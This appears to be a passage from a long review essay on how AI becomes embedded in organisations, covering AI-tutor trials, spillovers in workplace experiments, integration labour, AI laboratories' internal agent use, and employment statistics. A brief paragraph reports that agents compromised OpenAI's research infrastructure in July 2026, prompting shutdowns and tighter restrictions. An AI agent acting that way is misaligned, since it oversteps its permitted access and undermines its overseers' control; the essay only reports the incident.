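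The experimenters also decided who worked with whom. This made the comparison fair, but it meant the experiment could not show whether a researcher with AI would stop asking commercial colleagues for help. In Barley's theory, a tool alters an organisation by changing whom people turn to. To observe that change, experimenters would have to randomise only access to the AI, let people choose whom they work with, and record whom they consult over several months.

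In both trials, the AI responded to people's requests. An agent might do more about meetings, for example by checking each week whether there was anything to discuss and proposing to cancel if not, though the other participants would still have to agree. The professionals also used models that are old by today's standards, since *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, had already reported the main experiment in April 2025.

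### Three AI tutors in three places

Schools are good places to test whether surroundings determine a technology's effects, because researchers can assign whole classes to different conditions and measure every student's results. If surroundings matter a lot, AI tutors should have very different effects in different classrooms. At first sight, three trials reported in 2026 seem to confirm this.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers built maths lessons around Google's AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, in Tennessee. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied an assistant that the University of Maryland developed for its own courses.

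| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Pupils behind in maths in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Units in the lottery | 48 classrooms | 53 school grades | 30 instructors |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Place of the tutor | Part of lessons that teachers designed and led | One click away in daily remedial sessions | Optional, on the course website |
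| Use | 69% of pupils reached the planned 12 hours | The median pupil wrote to it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Comparison group | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Outcome | Maths test from an outside firm | School district's maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 between sections of the same course |

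In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of pupils worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, the class discussed it, and the teacher summed up. Google and Fab AI write that this was "not a technological fix" and call the teachers' contributions essential. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. No comparison class had the same lesson structure and devices without Gemini, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the AI.

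Tennessee's pupils also had support, with free software, compulsory sessions and a teacher in the room. Almost all of them tried Khanmigo, but when they made mistakes in an exercise session, the median pupil wrote to it only 17% of the time. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically beside the exercises, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how much pupils wrote to it. Gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the practice may explain all of them.

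In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers a different figure from the same trial, 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. This is a fair estimate of what the whole program can do for pupils who stay in it, but it doesn't isolate what the AI tutor adds.

Maryland's result is the hardest to believe, because the fall in grades is too large to come from a few questions to a chatbot. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that hardly anyone used the assistant, and that about 40% of those who did had a single session. If the whole fall came from the 15% who used it, their grades would have had to drop by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 1%.

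Either the assistant affected students who never used it, or the lottery happened to put different kinds of instructors into the two groups. The first could have happened if, for instance, students took the assistant's presence on the course website as permission to use ChatGPT for their assignments. But an uneven draw is also a real possibility with only 30 instructors, because students who share an instructor also share that person's teaching and marking.

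By a standard formula, if each instructor has m students and a share r of the variation in grades lies between instructors, n students provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. At Maryland, m was about 79, so if r were 0.1, the 2,379 students would provide only as much information as about 270. When Liu and colleagues included all courses, not just sections of the same course, the estimated fall was 0.29 and the evidence for it was weaker. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university's provost told Inside Higher Ed the study had produced no clear findings. The university has held off on a wider release.

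The three estimates would not be directly comparable even if each were exactly right. The gain of 0.26 came in eight weeks, compared with classes without Gemini, while the gain of 0.06 came in a year, compared with classes that often had other maths software, so the first result is not four times as good as the second. A course grade depends on attendance and homework as well as on what a student knows. The learners ranged from sixth-graders to undergraduates, and the tools also differed. Khanmigo withholds answers, while Maryland's assistant gave them by default, and only two instructors had switched it to a tutoring mode by the end of term.

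### Better tests of the surroundings

Keeping the tool and the subject the same while changing how people use the tool is a better test of surroundings than comparing Sierra Leone with Maryland. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, did this across seven sections of an econometrics course in Chile, with a single AI assistant made for the course. One of two randomised interventions encouraged students to use the assistant before the midterm exam. Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption.

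The design of the tool also matters. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm.

Instructors can also shape both the tool and its surroundings. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, encouraged instructors to design whatever AI they thought would help their own students. Instructors created role-playing exercises, exam practice and coaches that answered questions with further questions, among other things. The researchers used a lottery to choose which classes started at once and which waited a term. Exam scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations with each class weighted equally,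 and by 0.32 with each student weighted equally. The exams were mostly on paper and supervised, so students could not simply have had AI answer them.

Li and colleagues attribute their result to the instructors' freedom to design, and contrast that result with trials of centrally designed tools. They may be right, but none of their classes received a centrally designed tool, so their explanation depends on a comparison with other studies, which has the same problems as comparing Sierra Leone with Maryland. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for classes of 0.02 to 0.51. The interval for Sierra Leone is similar.

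Institutional support does not always make a tool effective. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials in which elementary school pupils were given an AI reading program to use either alone or with a person beside them to keep them engaged. Nearly half of the pupils working alone never used the program, despite having time set aside for it. The human helpers raised average use by one to four minutes a week, but achievement did not improve. The lessons in Sierra Leone gave pupils something definite to do with the AI, whereas the reading helpers mostly got children to use the program a little longer.

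### When the comparison group changes too

An experiment also depends on the assumption that the people without the tool are unaffected by those who have it. If they are affected, their results no longer show what would have happened without the tool.

Such spillovers are common, and AI can produce them. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes one of the first randomised trials of AI in real classrooms, in which only teachers received an AI assistant. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and students of initially weaker teachers also scored lower on standardised final exams. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, adds that students found the classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important. The researchers would have missed these effects if they had only measured the teachers' time.

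Spillover is worse for the experiment when it reaches people in the comparison group. Suppose a support desk has 100 workers who each resolve 20 issues a day, and a lottery gives 50 of the workers an AI assistant.

In one version, all workers take issues from a shared queue. The assistant saves each user enough time to settle one extra issue a day. It also picks out easy issues for its users, which lets them each settle another three, while the other workers are left with harder issues and settle three fewer. The company compares the users' 24 issues a day with the other workers' 17 and concludes that the assistant adds seven per worker. If it then gives the assistant to all 100 workers, it will gain only one issue per worker a day, because they can't all have the easy issues.

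In the other version, the assistant helps its users settle four more issues a day. They save their best answers in a shared folder, which helps their colleagues settle two more a day than before. The company compares 24 with 22 and concludes that the assistant helps users settle only two more issues a day, half of its real effect.

| Issues per worker per day | Easy issues taken from colleagues | Good answers shared with colleagues |
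|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the assistant | 20 | 20 |
| Half have it: workers with it | 24 | 24 |
| Half have it: workers without it | 17 | 22 |
| Effect the experiment measures | 7 | 2 |
| Everyone has it | 21 | 24 |
| Effect of giving it to everyone | 1 | 4 |

Workers with the assistant resolve 24 issues in both versions, and the company sees only the two middle figures in each column. Including more workers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its error.

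In *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few*, Bingley, Dietrichson and colleagues (2026) measured a real case of the second kind, though it didn't involve AI. They randomly assigned 81 Danish schools, gave reading tuition to a few kindergartners in each treated school, and tested all the children. The children the program targeted gained 0.38 standard deviations, and classmates who never had a tutor gained at least 0.19. A trial that compared tutored and untutored children within the same school would have subtracted the classmates' gain from the result. Bingley and colleagues calculate that such evaluations understate the value of tutoring by a factor of two to three.

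Experiments that compare workers with and without an AI assistant can miss effects that reach both groups. Infrastructure is an extreme case because so many people depend on it. If AI led customers to expect instant answers everywhere, both groups would be under more pressure. The measured difference between them might be zero, even though the job had changed for everyone.

In the Copilot trial, so few workers had licences that those without one probably felt little effect from their colleagues' use, which makes the estimate for email fairly trustworthy. But the scarcity of licences also made it unlikely that anyone would reorganise meetings around Copilot. An experimenter who hands out enough licences to change how an office works will also change the work of people there who have none.

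### Assigning teams, firms or regions

The usual remedy is to assign whole groups. Suppose the company has 40 support desks and gives the assistant to everyone at 20 of them. It would compare 21 issues with 20 in the first version of the example and 24 with 20 in the second, and get the right answer both times, because sharing within a desk now counts as part of the effect instead of distorting it.

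Experimenters can also vary the share of people who get the tool. They might randomly assign offices to give it to none, a quarter or three quarters of their staff, then randomly choose who gets it within each office. The spillover is the difference in outcomes between workers without the tool in the three-quarters offices and workers in offices where nobody has it. Dillon and colleagues could not make this comparison because firms had not distributed licences across teams at random.

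Assigning whole groups makes an experiment less precise, as the calculation for Maryland's 30 instructors shows, and doesn't prevent spillovers between them. In Sierra Leone, classrooms with and without Gemini were in the same schools, and all the teachers had the same training in it. If a teacher in the comparison group borrowed ideas from a colleague in the Gemini group, the measured effect was too small. Oreopoulos and Low looked for spillovers between grades in Tennessee and found no sign of them, but had too few grades to rule them out.

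Assigning whole firms would capture most changes inside them, including new roles and reporting lines, but it would not account for competition between firms. If two firms start with 100 customers each and the one with AI takes five from the other, they end up ten customers apart, although the total number of customers hasn't changed. Assigning regions would include local competitors and the local job market. But there are few regions to assign, people and goods move between them, and a government would have to keep AI out of half of them for years.

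Few experimenters can withhold AI from a comparison group for long. The comparison group in the Copilot study waited about six months, and the one in Li and colleagues' trial of university classes waited a single term. Li and colleagues also excluded classes whose curriculum or exams changed substantially during the study. This rule, which they announced in advance, keeps the exam scores comparable, but it would also exclude any class whose instructor rebuilt the whole course in response to AI.

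It is also becoming harder to find people whom AI has not already affected. Workers without Copilot could open ChatGPT, and Maryland's students had other AI tools whichever instructor they had. Trials like these measure the effect of having one additional AI tool. They don't measure effects AI has already had on both groups, such as changes in the homework teachers set or how fast clients expect a reply, because those effects cancel out when researchers subtract one group's results from the other's.

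## How AI becomes embedded in organisations

In the Copilot trial, workers got through their email faster, but their meetings lasted as long as before. A technology becomes embedded when people build it into routines, software, training, contracts and expectations until it is hard to remove. Buying an AI tool is an early step in this process. Many organisations that have bought one may never get much further, and the number of licences they hold doesn't show which ones do.

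### From one employee's shortcut to dependence

Suppose a company manages 5,000 rented flats, and twelve employees handle the repair requests. One of them starts pasting tenants' long emails into a chatbot to summarise them, without telling anyone. A year later the company buys licences for all twelve. Its engineers then connect the AI system to the tenancy records and the contractors' calendars, so it can suggest a plumber and a time.

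Soon the system books plumbers for simple leaks by itself, and the staff deal mainly with complaints and disputed bills. The company stops looking for recruits who know the local trades, and newcomers learn the job from the system's suggestions. When the system fails one January morning, nobody in the office knows which plumber has the keys to which building.

| Step | Sign that a researcher could observe | Who does the work of fitting the system in |
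|---|---|---|
| Private use | Staff admit in an anonymous survey to using AI that the company hasn't bought | The employee, who explains the case to the chatbot and checks its answer |
| Licences | A contract, and records of who logs in | IT staff, and colleagues who show others how to use it |
| Links to data and software | The system can read or change company records | Engineers, and clerks who correct the records |
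| Redesigned routines | A form or approval disappears, or people take their questions to someone else | Managers who change the procedure, and staff who handle the exceptions |
| Changed hiring and training | Job advertisements and induction courses change | Trainers and experienced colleagues |
| Dependence | Work stops or gets much worse without the system | Anyone who still practises the old method |

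Real organisations don't always follow this order. A new company may hire people to work with AI from its first day, and another may cancel its licences after a year. Each step also leaves different records. Purchasing records would not show the employee's secret use of a chatbot, or whether the company ever changed how it books a plumber.

### The work of fitting it in

Software suppliers often speak of "deploying" AI. In *AI in Context*, a 2019 study for the research institute Data & Society, Mateescu and Elish prefer "integrate", because it makes people ask what they are integrating the technology into. They studied family-owned farms and grocery shops in the United States, and did 15 interviews and about ten hours of observation in 2018.

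The farmers were adopting precision agriculture, which uses data from sensors and machinery to make decisions such as how much fertiliser each part of a field needs. Suppliers promoted the tools on the assumption that farms had good internet connections, which many lacked. Some farmers had to rearrange fields for new machines, or barns and silos for the sensors. They also had to calibrate the sensors for local conditions and work out whether a better harvest came from following the software's advice or from the weather. The tools raised output per acre more than they saved labour, and often created more work for the farmer. One farmer in Indiana wanted to be out in the fields more but found it "more valuable" to sit at a computer.

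In the shops, much of this work was invisible to customers. One of the researchers put some bananas on a self-checkout machine and, when the price appeared, was impressed that the machine could recognise fruit. The attendant laughed and explained that she had typed in the code from her own station. Mateescu and Elish call people in her position "human infrastructure" because the system would not work properly without them. Shop staff also guided confused customers, dealt with breakdowns and, when a location system failed, searched the aisles for shoppers. The machines generally hadn't replaced workers but had put more pressure on them, and employers seldom recognised or paid for the new skills.

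The study is small, and some of its technology was simple even for 2018. A camera with a current AI model can tell a banana from a leek, so that part of the attendant's job may not last. But better models have not ended the work of correcting AI, and checking a mathematical manuscript takes far more expertise than recognising a banana. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

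AI depends partly on people who work outside the organisation that uses it. Mateescu and Elish connect the attendants they describe with earlier research on hidden labour, including work by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri on the people behind apparently automatic services. These people label images, rate answers or remove offensive material, often as contractors paid by the task. If a company replaces five clerks with a service that needs two data workers abroad, its own records show the loss of five jobs but leave out the two data workers.

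Integration work is part of the unmeasured investment in the productivity J-curve, but it matters who makes that investment. Mateescu and Elish found that large farms with financial backing could afford experiments more easily than small ones. An office has the same problem on a smaller scale if the company counts the hours AI saves but not the evenings a clerk spends correcting addresses so that the system can find them.

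Liu offers a way to include these costs when several agents work together. The formula for an arrangement's efficiency is

efficiency = (quality × probability of success) / (1 + λ × cost),

where cost includes computing, checking, management and the effort of passing information from one agent to the next, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose λ is 1 and a single agent scores 0.80 for quality, with a 0.90 chance of success and a cost of 0.20. Its efficiency is 0.72 / 1.20, or 0.60. A planner, a writer and a reviewer together might score 0.90 with a 0.95 chance of success, but cost 0.60 because someone has to check what each passed to the next. Their efficiency is 0.855 / 1.60, or about 0.53. The team's output is better, yet the company would do well to keep the single agent.

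The formula helps explain why connecting an AI system takes more than technical work, though it doesn't measure what companies actually spend on checking. Somebody has to decide which of the system's outputs may go straight into the company's routines, what evidence must come with them, and where a person has to approve the result. Liu calls such a set of rules an "interface organization". At the property company, these rules might let the system book a plumber for up to £200 but not refuse a repair.

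### Having AI and reorganising around it

Adoption figures can include software that people have but don't use. An industry analyst told Mateescu and Elish that official figures for farming were probably misleading, because most John Deere equipment came with the software already installed and nobody could tell whether farmers used it. Some farmers collected the data but left it on the machine. Similarly, some office workers who won a Copilot licence never opened the program.

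*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) analysed a US Census Bureau survey that asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. These figures are much too old to describe businesses in late 2026, but the survey's follow-up questions are still useful because they asked what businesses had changed. Even then, many of the businesses that used AI had also trained staff, bought cloud services or developed new workflows, though a new workflow could be anything from a checklist to a new department. Few had cut jobs because of AI.

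The person who fills in such a questionnaire may not know about employees' private use of AI, and may not think that a chatbot in the accounts department helps to "produce goods or services". The results also depend on whether researchers count businesses or people. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, one has 910 employees and the other nine have ten each. Only the large firm uses AI. A fifth of its staff use it in a given week, and it has redesigned the work of one department of 50 people.

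| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of firms use AI? | 10% |
| What share of workers have an employer that uses AI? | 91% |
| What share of workers used AI this week? | 18% |
| What share of workers are in a department redesigned around AI? | 5% |

All four figures are correct, and a journalist could report any of them as the adoption rate. Only the last comes close to measuring reorganisation, and it is the hardest to collect because someone has to judge what counts as a redesign. Even a redesign may leave roles much as they were. The Finnish accounting firm that Ruissalo studied changed how it coded most purchase invoices, but its accountants' roles shifted only gradually.

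An AI supplier's records would measure use more exactly, because the supplier can count every request. But a thousand requests a day from one company could come from a thousand curious employees or from one program that processes invoices overnight. Losing the service would have very different consequences in each case, and distinguishing them requires looking at what the company does with the answers as well as the supplier's count.

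### Inside the AI laboratories

The companies that develop AI have probably gone furthest in using it for their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. The median researcher used them only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth of researchers by usage exceeded $7,000 a day. Until June, the agents ran for less time in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked.

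OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), on November 18. It put the October median at $2,400 a day, as The Rundown AI reports, and the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). From $600 to $2,400 is two doublings in about two months, which fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher. OpenAI runs its own models and presumably pays less, but another company working the same way would pay something closer to the full price.

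OpenAI also estimated how often agents finish a task without anyone stepping in. The share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Part of this rise may come from researchers choosing better which tasks to give agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs (the long computations that produce a model) but only 25% of difficult coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. If those rates stayed the same but researchers went from delegating one check for every four coding tasks to three checks for every two, the overall success rate would rise from about 36% to about 57%. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change during the year, so its figures combine better agents with better delegation. The better delegation is at least as interesting for a study of how AI becomes embedded,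 because it means people had learned what the agents were good for and changed their work to suit.

OpenAI's September report gives less prominence to its best evidence of organisational change. Several teams used to hold office hours, when researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions and now spends the time improving its systems. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people where those questions have gone instead. These are a company's own records of a change in whom people turn to, which is the crucial step in Barley's theory. The agents weren't assigned at random, so better documentation or more reliable systems may account for some of the decline. The report also doesn't cover what the helpers lost.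 People who answer questions all day learn what is going wrong across a company, and they may now have to learn it some other way.

Researchers still decide what to work on. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In OpenAI's November interviews, interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", though one had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage over AI in coming up with ideas. They credited humans with the ideas sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

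Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories also publish how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power.

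In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind said it had automated some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but had found no significant acceleration of the whole process. Decrypt reported that month that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This does not mean that Google's engineers use AI less than Anthropic's, because an engineer who gives an agent a broad instruction and then corrects one detail might count towards both Claude's 26% at Anthropic and the 88% at Google.

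A company can hand much of its work to AI and speed up only a little, because the remaining work takes as long as before. Suppose writing code takes 30 days of a 100-day project and agents make it ten times faster. The coding then takes three days and the whole project takes 73, so the project is 1.37 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 70 days. For this reason, OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It names computing power as another limit.

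The laboratories' leaders describe the matter inconsistently. On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a finding of no significant acceleration at most seven weeks earlier, unless much had changed since the company collected its data or the two statements refer to different things.

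In the best-documented workplaces in this field, the company decides what outsiders may see, which limits what they can check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and thought that AI assistance probably explained most of this. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

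### Why a laboratory is an unusual workplace

Staff at an AI laboratory build the agents they use. If an agent keeps failing at a task, they can tell the people who train it or train it themselves, while a property company can only complain to its supplier. Researchers also work almost entirely on computers, in code that an agent can run and test within minutes, whereas a plumber's repair can look fine for a week and then leak.

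The laboratories can afford more computing than most other employers would pay for. Their employees are likely to be keen on AI, and the companies benefit from showing that their products transform work, though they also have reasons for caution, since claims of very fast progress invite regulation. OpenAI's definition of a researcher includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so the figures cover more than a few enthusiasts, but everyone counted works at OpenAI.

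An accountancy firm or a hospital therefore can't predict its own use of AI from these numbers. It may never use AI as intensively, or may do so only after prices fall. The laboratories are more useful as evidence of what becomes possible when an organisation has the tools, the money and the willingness. Even there, in the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

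### Testing AI against the properties of infrastructure

Asking whether AI has Star and Ruhleder's eight properties of infrastructure is a stricter test than asking whether it is important. The answer can differ between a laboratory and an ordinary office. The table covers five of the properties.

| Property | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddedness | OpenAI's researchers use agents throughout the day in their code and experiments. Copilot sits inside office software, but meetings carried on around it | Met in laboratories, partly met in offices |
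| Transparency | Researchers step in on long tasks, accountants check doubtful invoice codes and radiologists compare AI results with their own opinions | Not met for work that matters |
| Reach or scope | The 66 firms in the Copilot trial used the same tool for many kinds of work, but some hardly used it | Met for availability, uneven in practice |
| Learned as part of membership | New support workers learned to write from the software's suggestions. A young farmer was happy to have a screen in the tractor, which his uncle found "mentally fatiguing" | Beginning |
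| Links with conventions of practice | OpenAI's researchers ask colleagues for technical help less often | Met in one laboratory, little evidence elsewhere |

Of infrastructure's properties, AI does worst on transparency. People switch on a lamp without checking the voltage, but a sensible accountant checks an AI model's answers about tax. More reliable models may make checking unnecessary for routine tasks, but they could first make people worse at it, because it is hard to stay alert for an error that occurs once in 500 cases.

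AI runs on an installed base of computers, networks and databases that organisations already had, and is affected by their faults. Farmers without broadband couldn't use tools that required it, and an AI system that reads a property company's records will send plumbers to the wrong flat if the records are wrong. Organisations also depend on a small number of suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell most of the world's rented computing power, and many software companies build on models from a handful of laboratories. A company with three AI suppliers may therefore find that all three rent the same model.

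Dependence on a supplier can lead to a struggle over who controls the equipment. John Deere and other manufacturers tried to use copyright law and licence agreements to stop farmers from modifying or repairing the software in their tractors. Some farmers responded by forming groups to hack their own machines, and a black market in pirated software developed. Mateescu and Elish mention this only in passing, but it is a good example of late-stage embedding because farmers who own their tractors may still need the manufacturer's permission to make the repairs they need to harvest their crops.

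AI meets Star and Ruhleder's criterion on standards in how models connect to other software, but not in how they respond. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to files, databases and other programs, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. With such a protocol, engineers can connect a company's records once and then use them with models from several suppliers. There is no such standard for the models' behaviour. Two models may interpret the same instruction differently, so a company that changes supplier has to test its procedures again.

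Breakdowns give the most direct evidence of dependence. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies, cut many people off from ChatGPT. Some of them presumably learned only then that they relied on Cloudflare. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people had complained. A newer model was evidently not enough for people used to the old one. Most of the publicised complaints came from individuals, but a company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model has a similar problem when its supplier retires that model.

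The support desk that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied is counterevidence, because its workers coped well when outages cut off the AI's suggestions. Workers might have coped less well if the company had hired only people who had never worked without the software.

OpenAI had a more serious interruption in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 it temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while teams rebuilt their workflows under tighter restrictions.

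On August 7, OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used roughly a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. Researchers had lost access to one model and quickly found other uses for the same chips. They could find another model to study far more easily than they could have replaced the chips or the service that ran the training. Judged by how hard it is to replace when it becomes unavailable, the computing that AI runs on is clearly infrastructure, but the evidence for AI itself is mixed.

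### The case that AI is still a replaceable tool

A sceptic could accept all of this and still call AI a tool, and would be right about organisations that have bought licences and changed nothing else. Most organisations did the same work without AI a few years ago, and many employees remember how. Organisations can cancel a licence at the end of the year, and shared protocols make it easier to change supplier. Workers at the support desk managed through outages. If the property company's system failed in its first month, the twelve employees would go back to telephoning plumbers and would probably be only mildly annoyed.

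The argument about changing supplier is weaker than it looks, however, because a household can switch electricity companies in an afternoon and electricity is still infrastructure. Standards often make each supplier easier to replace while making everyone more dependent on the thing supplied. The more important question is whether an organisation could do without AI of any kind, and what it would lose by doing so.

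In an OpenAI survey of 101 of its staff, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. Because the question was hypothetical, respondents did not have to name the colleagues who would leave or spend three months without their expertise. Even so, the answer suggests that they valued the agents far more than a minor software tool such as a spell-checker.

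An organisation can get better evidence of how much it depends on a system by switching it off for a day than by running a survey. The property company could announce the date in advance and record what staff couldn't do. If repairs were only slower, the system would be a useful tool, but if nobody could find out who had the keys, the company would know that it had come to depend on the system and could start a list of plumbers before winter.

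## What employment and output statistics show

If a property company starts booking its plumbers through an AI system, the change will show up in national statistics only if the company hires fewer people to handle repair requests or pays them less. Supporters of the substitution view can reasonably argue that these effects are what matter. If AI changes work as deeply as some sociologists expect, it should eventually change how many people employers want, for which jobs and at what pay. Payroll records also cover millions of workers, including those at companies that would never admit an ethnographer.

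### The task model

The strongest version of the substitution view does not assume that everything around an automated task stays the same. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo show how one technology can either reduce or increase the demand for labour. They number the tasks that go into a product from N − 1 to N, with the newest at the top. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, where every task earns an equal share of income,

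W × L = (N − I) × Y

where W is the wage, L the number of workers and Y the value of output. The left side is the total wage bill, which measures the demand for labour. Since the whole range has a length of one, N − I is the share of tasks that people do.

Automation lets machines do more tasks, so people do a smaller share of them (the displacement effect). It also cuts costs, which lets producers sell more and raises output (the productivity effect). If new tasks appear that people do better than machines, people's share grows again, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

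Suppose a translation agency does ten tasks, from quoting a price to sending the invoice, and each earns £100,000 a year. People do all ten, so the wage bill is £1 million if we ignore rent and profit. Then software takes over the first drafts, page layout and invoices.

| | Value of output | Tasks that people do | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | £1,000,000 | 10 of 10 | £1,000,000 |
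| Three tasks automated, sales up 5% | £1,050,000 | 7 of 10 | £735,000 |
| Three tasks automated, sales up 50% | £1,500,000 | 7 of 10 | £1,050,000 |
| Three tasks automated, then a new human task replaces one of them, sales up 30% | £1,300,000 | 8 of 10 | £1,040,000 |

If people still do seven of the ten tasks, sales have to grow by 43% before the wage bill recovers (1 divided by 0.7 is about 1.43), compared with 25% if they still do eight. When mediocre software takes over three tasks, it is worse for staff than excellent software that takes over the same three, because it saves little money and so does little to raise sales. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so".

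The agency may also win its extra sales from rivals, whose translators then lose work. A study of the agency alone would find that software had created jobs, even if it had reduced employment across the industry.

### Which jobs are exposed

To apply the model, researchers need to know which tasks AI can do. An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work a technology could perform or speed up. *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) describes how researchers have produced these scores. For the best-known ranking, first released in 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne started from 70 occupations labelled by hand. A statistical model then scored the other occupations on nine characteristics that make work hard to automate, such as the need for persuasion or nimble fingers. More recently, Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate individual tasks.

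In 2013, Frey and Osborne classed 47% of American jobs as high-risk, meaning that computers might be able to do them within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, more Americans have jobs. That doesn't refute the estimate, which covered what would be technically possible rather than what employers would do. But later researchers who allowed for differences between jobs with the same title arrived at far lower figures.

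The order of the 2013 ranking has also held up badly. Gao and Huang used AI models to split 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small steps, then grouped the steps by wording. The two most extreme groups were physical work with tools, which was at the high-risk end of the 2013 scores, and planning and design, which is at the high-risk end of scores for language models. A school-leaver who used the 2013 ranking to find a safe career could easily have chosen one near the top of the current ranking. Better robots might reverse the order again. Part of the reversal comes from a change in what researchers count as automation, and the middle of the ranking did not simply reverse.

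A single score also averages over very different kinds of work. A language model can answer a plumber's customers and write the invoices, but it can't fix the sink. And the score doesn't measure whether any plumber uses AI.

### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most closely watched study of AI and employment, combines scores of how exposed each occupation is to language models with payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The study follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure and measures changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

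The sample shows no widespread job losses. Overall employment grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other three. The shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

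The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Base pay hardly changed, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

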